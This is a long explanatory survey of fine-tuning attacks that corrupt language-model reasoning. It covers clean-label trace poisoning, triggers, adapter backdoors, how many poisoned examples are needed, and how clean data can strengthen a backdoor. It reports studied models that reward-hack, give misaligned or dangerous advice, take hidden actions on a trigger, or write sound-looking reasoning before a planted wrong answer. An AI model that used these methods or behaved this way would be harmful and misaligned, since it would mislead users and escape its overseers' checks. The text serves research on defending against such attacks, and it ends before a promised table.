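# Fine-tuning attacks that distort how a language model reasons

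## What does it mean to attack a model's reasoning through fine-tuning?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on a much smaller dataset of their own, which is called fine-tuning. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning costs little enough that individual developers now use it to turn a general model into a programming assistant or a specialist in some field.

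A fine-tuning attack uses fine-tuning against the people who rely on the finished model. The attacker alters the training data or the weights so that the model misbehaves in a chosen way, preferably without anyone noticing. Researchers have studied such attacks on language models for years, mostly focusing on the model's final output. A smaller and newer body of work concerns the reasoning that leads to that output.

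### Training on worked examples

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Some developers teach this by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own traces and training favours the ones that score well. Others use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples from a dataset. People who build on public datasets mostly use supervised fine-tuning, according to *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), one of the main studies of fine-tuning attacks on reasoning.

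Each worked example is a triple (*q*, *c*, *r*) of a question, a reasoning trace and a final response. The training software presents the question and adjusts the model's weights to make each word fragment of the recorded trace, and then of the recorded response, slightly more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the trace is a good argument. Traces are often thousands of word fragments long, while the response may be a single number, so nearly all the text the model learns to reproduce is reasoning.

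The datasets can be small. One popular collection, s1K, holds 1,000 triples. Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on it in about three hours and twenty minutes, using four high-end graphics processors.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without changing its original weights, by training an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. LoRA is the best-known method for making one. Because adapters are small files, people share them freely, and a user can attach a stranger's adapter to a model they already trust. Li and colleagues count both adapter training and full retraining as fine-tuning. They exclude attacks that work only through the prompt, since those don't change any weights.

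### Poisoned data, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means placing altered examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classes data poisoning and harmful fine-tuning as attacks that run from data to model, unlike attacks that steal data or copy a model.

Most earlier poisoning attacks on reasoning models used examples with a planted phrase in the question, a faulty reasoning trace and an incorrect answer. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that such examples are comparatively easy to catch by checking the answers against a key. Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem by keeping the question and the correct answer and altering only the trace. It changes a small share of the triples, typically 1% or less in their experiments, from (*q*, *c*, *r*) to (*q*, *c\**, *r*), where *c\** is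 the altered trace.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which malicious training examples teach the model to give a response chosen by the attacker whenever the trigger appears. Li and colleagues think it is out of date to picture a trigger as a secret password. Their survey treats a trigger as a class of conditions, because published triggers now include long text templates, themes, a switch of language and numerical patterns in the model's internal representation of words.

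In *Thought-Transfer*, the attacker picks a target task, meaning a subject or kind of question on which the model should misbehave, but the poisoned dataset contains no questions from that task. Chaudhari and colleagues describe their attack as needing no inserted trigger, though under Li and colleagues' wider definition the subject could just as well be called the trigger. Either way, searching the training data for strange phrases would turn up nothing. Chaudhari and colleagues score the model's response to each test question as 1 if the intended misbehaviour appears and 0 if it does not, and the average score is the attack success rate.

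Li and colleagues reserve the term "safety alignment drift" for a broad change in what a model will and won't do that happens without a trigger. They say one fine-tuning attack can produce both drift and a backdoor.

### Reasoning patterns, and the names for corrupting them

A reasoning pattern is a recognisable way of getting from question to answer. For example, two students might use different patterns to find the expected sum of two fair dice. One adds the average of each die, 3.5 + 3.5, to get 7. The other lists all 36 equally likely outcomes, adds up their sums to get 252, and divides by 36 to get 7. Since the answers match, only the working shows which method each student used. Other reasoning patterns include checking an assumption before using it and looking for quick confirmation of a first guess.

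Patterns carry over to new questions, whether or not they help there. Listing the outcomes also gives the expected value of the *larger* of the two dice (161/36, or about 4.47), but adding averages doesn't help. People train models on traces because patterns transfer, and attackers exploit the same effect. Chaudhari and colleagues start from the observation that a trace both guides the solution of its own problem and encodes habits that can transfer to others.

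The literature has no settled name for corrupting such habits. *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), uses "reasoning path corruption" to mean inserting flawed logic or false facts into the intermediate steps while leaving the model's overall instructions in place. Chaudhari and colleagues call their version an "indirect targeted poisoning attack". Other papers use "reasoning-path" or "chain-of-thought" backdoors for the same idea, so a reader who searches for only one of these terms will miss much of the work.

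Hu and colleagues also offer the fullest classification so far, which sorts reasoning backdoors by how they act on the model:

- *Associative* attacks tie a trigger directly to an output, so that the model skips its reasoning. One example trains a model to stop thinking and answer at once when the trigger appears.
- *Passive* attacks plant rules that the model then follows. Path corruption belongs here, and so does an attack that makes a model write needlessly long traces.
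- *Active* attacks supply bad worked examples from which the model itself generalises a flawed pattern.

The active attacks in the survey are mostly placed in prompts or in documents that the model reads while answering, and they don't change its weights. Fine-tuning attacks on reasoning therefore fall mainly into the passive category, though they don't fit it very well. *Thought-Transfer*, which came out after the survey, works through training data, like the survey's passive attacks, but relies on the model to generalise, which is how the survey defines active ones. It also doesn't use the carefully engineered triggers that the survey considers necessary for passive attacks. The classification helps organise the earlier papers but is less useful for placing the newer ones.

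### A grid of reasoning and answers

Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) devised a simpler scheme for *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, an experiment in which a model's reasoning deteriorates in stages. They grade each response's reasoning and answer separately. The reasoning is correct if it is valid and sufficient to support the answer, weak if it goes in the right direction but omits a necessary step, and incorrect if any step is false or does not follow. The answer is either right or wrong. This gives six possible combinations, and responses to the dice question can fall into any of them.

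| Reasoning | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Each die averages 3.5, and 3.5 + 3.5 = 7. Answer: 7 | Each die averages 3.5, and 3.5 + 3.5 = 7. Answer: 8 |
| Weak | A die averages 3.5. Answer: 7 | A die averages 3.5. Answer: 3.5 |
| Incorrect | The sums run from 2 to 12, and the midpoint of a range is always its average. Answer: 7 | A die averages 3, which is half of 6, and 3 + 3 = 6. Answer: 6 |

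A test that compares final answers with a key only separates right answers from wrong ones. It passes every right answer, including one that rests on a false rule. The midpoint rule gives the correct average of 7 for the sum of two dice because the possible sums are spread evenly around their midpoint. For the larger of two dice, the rule gives 3.5, but the correct average is 4.47. A model that had learned this rule would get full marks until it was asked a question on which the rule fails, and a benchmark may not contain one. When an answer is wrong, the test can't show whether the model used a broken method or made a slip in the last line.

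By Imu and colleagues' definition, correct reasoning supports the answer given, so the cell that combines correct reasoning with a wrong answer should be empty, and their stages skip it. Outputs can fall into this cell only if one grades the trace separately from the answer. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) describes an attack designed to produce such outputs. When a trigger is present, the model writes natural, sound-looking reasoning and then gives a wrong answer that the attacker has specified. A reviewer who read only the traces would miss the attack. An answer check would catch it if the test questions contained the trigger, but there is no reason to expect that they would.

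The grid applies to training examples as well as to a model's responses, and the same attack can fall in different cells for each. For example, clean-label training examples have right answers by definition, but a model trained on them may later give wrong ones. The grid also only works for questions with a known correct answer, and many questions that people ask a model have none. If someone asks for advice on protecting their privacy online and the model steers them towards one company's product, as in one of the *Thought-Transfer* scenarios, the response may contain nothing that could be marked wrong.

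### Three different aims

News coverage tends to group together attackers with different goals. Some want a model that no longer refuses, and such models are shared openly. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July, Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". These labels disclose the change, so there is little deceit involved, and fine-tuning is only one way to remove refusals.

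Other attackers want the model to give a particular wrong answer under a particular condition, and the reasoning is incidental to them. A trigger can make the model skip its reasoning altogether, or the model can reason without error and still give the wrong answer, as in *MirageBackdoor*.

An attacker who wants to distort a model's reasoning wants it to argue badly in one recognisable way, or on one subject, and otherwise work normally. This report discusses missing refusals and planted answers only where they help explain distorted reasoning. These aims overlap, since bad reasoning often ends in a wrong answer. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that somebody corrects every final answer before the user sees it. This would defeat an attacker who planted an answer, but it might not much hinder one who distorted the reasoning, because a person who reads a bad argument for a true conclusion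 can still come away believing the argument.

### Who could do it, and to whom

Li and colleagues sort attackers by what they can access. The most common assumption in the literature is that attackers can only insert examples into the training data. Others can edit the weights directly, or publish an adapter for strangers to download and merge. The remaining group can only upload data to a company's fine-tuning service and observe the output. Publishing a dataset, an adapter or a whole model seems the most natural way to distort other people's models. *Trained to betray* (2026), by Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, treats datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as routes for supply-chain attacks.

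These positions give an attacker very different amounts of power. The dataset publisher in *Thought-Transfer* knows that users will fine-tune on public traces and knows which subject to corrupt, but does not know which model they will train, has no access to its weights, and cannot intervene once it is running. The publisher in *MirageBackdoor* controls the training and releases the finished checkpoint, while the people who download it see neither the data nor the training logs. Imu and colleagues assume the most powerful attacker, who can reach both the training process and the software that handles users' input at deployment. This attacker is close to an insider, so their results provide little evidence of what an outsider could do by publishing a dataset.

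Anyone who trains on public traces is exposed, and so are the users of the resulting model, who will probably never hear of the dataset. Chaudhari and colleagues listed the monthly Hugging Face downloads of some popular reasoning datasets in January 2026:

| Dataset | Owner | Examples | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k | Open Thoughts | 228,000 | 76,000 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | Open R1 | 450,000 | 14,000 |
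| OpenMathReasoning | Nvidia | 5.7 million | 12,000 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-17k | Bespoke | 17,000 | 7,000 |
| Medical-O1-SFT | FreedomAI | 90,000 | 6,000 |
| s1K | Simple Scaling | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Nobody has suggested that any of these datasets is poisoned. The download counts show roughly how far a poisoned dataset could spread if it became as popular, though one person can download a file many times and never train on it. Size matters at least as much, because it affects whether people can check the data. A careful person could read all of s1K in a few weeks, but OpenMathReasoning is too long for anyone to realistically read in full, with traces that often run to thousands of tokens.

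People who download finished models have a related problem. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in the name, most of them uploaded by individuals and some downloaded millions of times. All of them differ from the original weights on purpose, so finding a difference doesn't tell a user whether someone slipped in a further change.

### Has anyone done it?

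As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of a case outside research in which someone trained distorted reasoning into a model and released it.

The malicious models that people have caught carry ordinary malware. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site on 26 November and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 total downloads. (The "victims" in the title are downloads, and Düzgün concedes that the number of people may be lower.) In the larger of two campaigns, the attackers had added a remote-access program to the end of the model files, which loading software doesn't read. Both campaigns also tampered with the chat template, a small program that formats each conversation before the model receives it. The malicious changes were outside the weights, which Düzgün's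 repair tool leaves unchanged. Two days before the scan, an account had published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model. Instead of weights, its files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security firm JFrog.

Microsoft distinguishes malicious code placed in a model's files from model poisoning, where the weights themselves encode a learned response to a trigger. The security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an openly available model this way in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Microsoft's researchers have also shown that small edits to a model's weights can create a backdoor, though they say they have not yet seen the technique in use, according to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks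 to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (2026).

It is debatable how reassuring this is. Düzgün's tool inspects files without running the model, and no tool of that kind could detect how a model argues. Malware also leaves a program that an analyst can take apart, whereas distorted reasoning would leave ordinary-looking weights and a model somewhat worse at one kind of argument. Careless training with no malicious intent can produce the same result.

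## How can a handful of examples change a model, and does clean data dilute them?

Supervised fine-tuning scores a model on every token, or word fragment, of the recorded trace and response. Let *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ be the tokens of one example's trace followed by those of its response. The loss is the number that training pushes down, and it has one term per token:

loss = − Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

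Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the next recorded token, given the question *q* and the recorded text before that token. The question's tokens usually add no terms, because the model doesn't have to generate them.

Suppose the trace has 4,000 tokens and the answer has 50. The loss then has 4,050 terms, and about 99% of them come from the trace. An attacker who changes only the trace can alter up to 80 times as many terms as one who changes only the answer. Clean-label poisoning therefore loses very little of the training signal by leaving the answer unchanged.

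Counting terms is only a rough guide to influence, since the terms differ in size. A model learns more from text it was unlikely to write than from text it would have written anyway. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, but one with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3. In an invented example, an attacker rewrites 200 tokens of the trace in an unfamiliar style, with an average loss of 3 each. The other 3,800 trace tokens average 0.5, and the answer tokens average 0.1 because they are easy to predict once the trace has stated the result. The rewritten passage is then 5% of the terms but 24% of the loss (600 out of 2,505), and the answer adds only 5 to the total.

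A few altered reasoning traces can change a model partly because their effects add up. Most of a fine-tuning dataset may resemble what the model already writes, so the corrections it produces are small and point in many directions. Altered traces that share one bad habit all push the model the same way on every pass through the data.

### A change that shows in only one context

An adapter can make a behaviour depend on context with very few parameters. The smallest kind of LoRA adapter, of rank one, adds the product of two vectors, *v* and *u*, to a layer's weight matrix. For an internal signal *x*, this changes the layer's output by *v* × (*u* · *x*), so *v* sets the direction of the change and *u* determines how strongly it applies to each input. If *u* · *x* is 0.02 on ordinary prompts and 0.9 on prompts about the attacker's subject, the change is 45 times larger on that subject. A rank-one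 adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 8,192 parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

Such a solution exists as a matter of algebra, but training may not find it. Training did find one in an experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which taught a small model to answer in German whenever the user had a particular name. Adapters of rank 1, 4, 8, 16 and 64 all worked, with average peak success between 83% and 94%, so the extra capacity helped little.

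A model may not need the detector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that adding a single fixed vector at the same position in every prompt still produced behaviour that depended on what the prompt contained. A possible explanation is that the vector interacts with the model's existing attention mechanism, which already treats the triggering words differently. The result held on prompts like those in training, but both this method and LoRA had poor accuracy on the real test.

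*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason why ordinary accuracy can survive poisoning. It analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, a model small enough to solve exactly. The attacker marks and relabels a small share of one class in the training data. To a first approximation, this shifts the two classes' safety margins by opposite amounts, and the effects on accuracy cancel. The remaining loss of accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so halving the share cuts the loss to about a quarter.

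Seddik and Seddik also calculated how much stronger, and so more conspicuous, the trigger must be when an attacker poisons fewer examples. With 100 times fewer examples, it must be 10 times stronger if the neuron's internal features stay fixed during training, but only about 3.2 times stronger if training can adapt them, as it does in modern networks. They found the same ordering in small image classifiers. Nobody has derived a comparable result for a language model that writes thousands of tokens, so the theory makes it plausible that a few poisoned examples could affect such a model but doesn't predict how many it would take.

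In practice, poisoning can also change the rest of the model's behaviour. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares poisoned models with cleanly fine-tuned ones. Accuracy barely differed on three common benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the difference ranged from −7.5 to +10 points.

### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

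Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the percentage of the training data the attacker controlled. By that measure, large models are fairly safe, because an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount of text to control even 0.1% of their training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, by more than 50.

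The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250, with rises above 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked about equally well even though the share fell more than twentyfold.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to drop its refusals when a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor that switched the output language, but Chaudhari and colleagues' reasoning attack still had an 80% success rate after more clean fine-tuning.

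None of these experiments altered a reasoning trace. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more data, and later work suggests it does.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to take a hidden extra action when a trigger appeared. Across 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached their 90% success threshold, and in the runs with the fewest clean examples, 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, the attack usually worked. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed here was several times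 larger than 250. Near the boundary, chance strongly affected the results. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training loss but success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

Far fewer examples can be enough for a simpler task. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors (2026)*, average attack success against a classifier rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 73% with 20, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed around 95%.

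Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful action in the pretraining text of a 4-billion-parameter agent and then trained it further on clean data. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt was harmful. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the success rate was 20.0%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was only 1.4%, even though this was ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. The experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text matters more, because the size of the corpus stayed fixed and both fell together. The same limit applies to Chaudhari and colleagues' test, in which raising the poisoned share of the reasoning data to 2% increased the success rate from zero to over 80%.

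One result suggests the opposite. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used innocuous-looking text to give models a liking for a chosen person, country or religion. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the number of poisoned examples did not make the attack more effective when their share stayed at 40%.

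Participants in the LessWrong discussion *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggested that a liking for a country, which has no trigger, should show in any relevant answer, so every clean example trains the model a little against it. When a behavior does depend on a trigger, they suggested, clean examples without that trigger don't train the model against what it does when the trigger appears.

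An experiment by Clarke and colleagues fits this explanation well. Clean data diluted a general trait but not one tied to a trigger. After they fine-tuned a model on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, 19% to 25% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to the user's interests. Adding 30,000 ordinary examples cut the rate to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. When they put a trigger on the same 1,500 examples and again added 30,000 ordinary ones, 49% to 54% of answers were misaligned with the trigger present and 3% to 5% without it. That trigger was an instruction to behave badly, which may have inflated the figure, but a meaningless tag also gave 39% to 44% with 6,000 poisoned examples.

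Clean data can also make a triggered behaviour more precise. Among the *SilentCall* runs where the attack took hold, 31 of the 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones rarely misfired, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In all the studies so far, the poisoned examples either worked without much help or failed. In four settings, Clarke and colleagues found poisoned data that did little or nothing by itself but created a backdoor once they mixed in clean data. They call this homeopathic learning, after homeopathy's false claim that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

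The first uses subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text with no visible connection to it. A "teacher" model, instructed to answer in German, wrote lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned a particular user name. A filter kept only digits and list punctuation, so no German reached the training data. Clarke and colleagues then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the lists. When they used 5,000 of these lists, the student never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German only when a chat prompt included the name, and did so for 72% of those prompts.

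The second setting has no teacher. The poisoned answers are now-obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, again tied to a user name, and the trait is a tendency to answer all sorts of questions like someone from the 19th century. The clean answers are bird names from the same book that people still use.

The third concerns reward hacking, satisfying the letter of a grading rule while missing its purpose. For example, a student whose definition will be graded on its density of technical words might just list such words. Clarke and colleagues paired answers like this with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly requests the unwanted behaviour during training. Developers use these prompts hoping the model will behave well when the request is absent. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

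The last setting is an image classifier for handwritten digits. The poisoned images are digits from 0 to 4 with a small mark in one corner and the false label 7. The experiment tests whether the mark also makes the classifier assign the label 7 to images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that were absent from the poisoned data.

| Setting | Poison alone | Mixture | Trait with poison alone | Trait with mixture | Mixture, no trigger |
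|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German from number lists | 5,000 | 5,000 + 100,000 clean | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | 600 | 600 + 20,000 clean | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Misalignment from reward hacking | 970 | 194 + 776 clean | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Misread digits | 500 | 500 + 9,000 clean | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The language-model figures are for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the reward-hacking row, both training sets had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, 7% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only 20% were poisoned, 16% of answers were misaligned. The training data contained only low-stakes cheating, but the fine-tuned model told someone whose niece might have swallowed a button battery that there was no need to call anyone. Under a prompt that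 only resembled the inoculation prompt, 9.5% of answers were misaligned.

The extra training that comes with more data doesn't seem to explain these results. In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture and still got 0%. Using 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones gave at most 4%. For the digits, adding correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered the misreading rate to 6.2%, so the kind of data added mattered. The reward-hacking runs all had the same number of training steps.

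The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The reward-hacking rates come from the worst of five checkpoints in each run, which raises them slightly. Another language model graded the bird-name answers, and its grading was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers it had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. A stricter second reader accepted 27.5% of a subset of 40. The real persona rate may therefore be half of what the table gives, or less, but that is still a large rise from almost zero.

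### Splitting the credit between task and trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small statistical model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continue a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). The student can't tell from the data which of them goes with the trait, so it has to split the association between them.

They use ridge regression, a method that fits the data while penalising large coefficients. Let the trait have size 1 in poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones. There are *P* poisoned and *M* clean examples, and *s* measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same kind of prompt. The student chooses a credit for the task, *w*₁, and a credit for the trigger, *w*₂, that minimise

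*P*(1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)² + *sM* *w*₁² + *a* *w*₁² + *k* *w*₂²

The first part is the error on poisoned examples, the second is the error on clean ones, and the last two are the penalty. The constant *a* is much smaller than *k* because the task shapes the whole prompt and response, so a small coefficient on it has a large effect, while a name is a faint signal and needs a large coefficient. Relying on the task therefore adds little to the penalty.

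Setting the derivatives to zero gives (*a* + *sM*)*w*₁ = *k* *w*₂. The two credits are inversely proportional to their costs, and each matching clean example makes it more expensive to credit the task. Solving for the trigger's credit gives

*w*₂ = 1 / (1 + *k*/*P* + *k*/(*a* + *sM*))

For example, if *a* = 1, *k* = 10 and *s* = 1, then with ten poisoned examples and no clean ones, the penalty for crediting the task is a tenth of the penalty for the alternative, so the task gets ten times the credit. Adding nine clean examples makes the two penalties equal, and with 99 the penalty for crediting the task is larger.

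| Poisoned examples | Matching clean examples | Credit to task | Credit to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 99 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The credits needn't add up to 1, because the penalty leaves part of the trait unexplained. When someone later chats with the student, the prompt may contain the name but not the number task, so only the trigger's credit can affect the reply. A student that has learned "number lists go with German" therefore appears unaffected in conversation. Adding more poisoned examples hardly changes this, as the row with 100 of them shows. The last row shows that clean data can't make a poison work if there is too little of it. Unrelated clean data, with *s* = 0, leaves the credits unchanged.

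Clarke and colleagues used *a* = 50 and *k* = 1,500 for their own curves. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the trigger's credit rises from 0.03 without clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 matching examples. These values are close to the observed response rates of 0% and 72%, but credit and response rate are different quantities, and they chose the constants for illustration.

Measurements inside the network provide better support. Clarke and colleagues found a "German" direction in the original model's internal state by instructing it to answer in German, then measured how far fine-tuning shifted the state along that direction. In a student trained only on poison, the shift was small with or without the name in the prompt (100 units with it, 51 without). In a student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units with the name. On other prompts, this student's internal state still moved by about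 207 units in total, but nearly at right angles to the German direction, and the language of its answers did not change.

Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis, which seems right, because some of its predictions are wrong. It predicts that poisoned data alone never works, but Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, and 200,000 gave 100% success. For a dataset of fixed size with closely matched clean data, it predicts the strongest effect when half the data is poisoned, but the effect in the German experiment peaked at 30% poison in one set of runs and 35% in another. It also predicts that more of both kinds of data should strengthen the backdoor, but in a further experiment with a misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples gave a rate of 70%, while 150,000 of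 each gave 26%.

### What the effect needs, and how far it might reach

The attack works only if the poisoned prompts have a feature that the clean prompts lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the German experiment, the attack's success rate fell to 0% in all nine versions they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

The attack also depends on the clean data resembling the poison. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers brought the German rate to 0%, but replacing half of them only reduced it. In the reward-hacking setting, the effect was less sensitive to the choice of clean data. The misalignment rate was 15.7% with closely matched clean data, 9.7% with general instruction data, and 6.0% with mathematics problems, compared with 6.7% for poison alone.

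The attack also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned the German backdoor from 500 poisoned lists but not from 400. Training software processes examples in batches, and this minimum was roughly one poisoned example per batch. With 500 poisoned lists, increasing the clean data beyond 100,000 lists weakened the backdoor again, so dilution helps the attacker only up to a limit. Predicting the result requires both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data.

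The training method matters too. The experiments used AdamW, a common procedure that adjusts the size of each weight's updates as training proceeds. With plain gradient descent, which lacks this adjustment, the student never answered in German. In the bird-name setting, it picked up a slight 19th-century manner, but did so equally with and without the name. Those runs may have trained too little. Full fine-tuning, without an adapter, also produced the German backdoor, but the backdoor later disappeared in six of nine runs.

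Souly and colleagues could not have seen this effect in their fine-tuning experiments because, for every poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. They varied only the unrelated data. Their finding that clean data makes little difference is therefore compatible with the finding that it can be essential.

The implications for reasoning attacks are less clear. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models on datasets they had constructed, mostly with one artificial name as the trigger, and did not check whether similar names would also work. The training answers were lists of numbers, names of birds and short replies to simple tasks, with no reasoning traces. A dataset with a few altered traces among hundreds of clean ones has the same general structure, with plenty of similar examples for contrast.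 If the altered traces also shared a subject that the clean ones lacked, that subject could act as the trigger, though nobody has tested this yet. Clarke and colleagues raise a related possibility, also untested, for developers who train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. The new model could pick up a flaw from one specialist and show it only in that specialist's field.

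## Does corrupting the written reasoning change the answer?

An attacker who alters only reasoning traces can change a model's answers only as far as those answers depend on the traces. In the experiment that tested this dependence most directly, traces that solved the wrong problem usually didn't lead to wrong answers, even though a model writes its answer after its trace, with the whole trace available to it.

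### An attack that reached the reasoning but rarely the answer

In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025), Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 examples of s1K plus 30 to 210 altered ones. Each altered example had a clean question and a clean final answer, but its reasoning trace drifted to a different problem and solved that instead. The trigger was the problem itself, however the user worded it, rather than a special phrase.

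The main experiment used four similar-looking arithmetic problems. Each asks for the last three digits of a long product, such as *x*! (all the whole numbers from 1 to *x* multiplied together) or the product of the first *x* Fibonacci numbers. The altered examples linked each of the first three problems to the next. The researchers then asked 400 test questions, 100 per problem, with values of *x* that weren't in the training data. They counted a trace as diverted only if it ended on the wrong problem, and an answer as diverted only if it addressed the wrong problem.

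| Altered examples | Share of training data | Diverted traces | Diverted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 73.0% |
| 60 | 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67.0% |
| 90 | 8.3% | 23.75% | 5.5% | 67.25% |
| 120 | 10.7% | 30.75% | 4.5% | 66.0% |
| 150 | 13.0% | 58.0% | 11.75% | 67.5% |
| 180 | 15.3% | 57.5% | 13.0% | 66.75% |
| 210 | 17.4% | 63.75% | 14.0% | 68.0% |

Fine-tuning on 30 altered examples had no effect. With 210, nearly two thirds of the reasoning traces ended on the wrong problem, but only 14% of the answers were to the wrong problem. Between 60 and 210 examples, the share of diverted traces rose sixfold, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

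The 63.75% figure understates how well the training worked, because the fourth problem was not linked to a later one. On the other three, between 70% and 83% of traces ended on a later problem. Two sets of programming problems showed the same gap at the highest dose. In one, 41.25% of traces and 9.25% of answers were diverted, and in the other, 35.75% of traces and 8.25% of answers were.

Foerster and colleagues also wanted the diversions to chain, so that a model would move from the first problem to the fourth even though no single training example did so. They spread the attack across examples to hide it, and a language model they used to screen the data did struggle to pick out the altered examples. But chains of two or more diversions were rare. At the highest dose, 3% of traces on the first problem ended on the third and none ended on the fourth. The highest rates at any dose were 9%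 for two diversions and 3% for three.

For any *x* of 15 or more, *x*! and the product of the first *x* Fibonacci numbers both end in 000, so the column of correct answers would include a model's answer marked correct even if it solved the second problem instead of the first. The 14% figure avoids this error because it is based on which problem the answer discusses. However, some answers went back to discussing the original problem but gave the number from the diverted trace, and the researchers' definition doesn't count these as diverted. The true influence of the traces may therefore be somewhat larger than 14%.

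General ability remained mostly intact. The table compares scores on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500).

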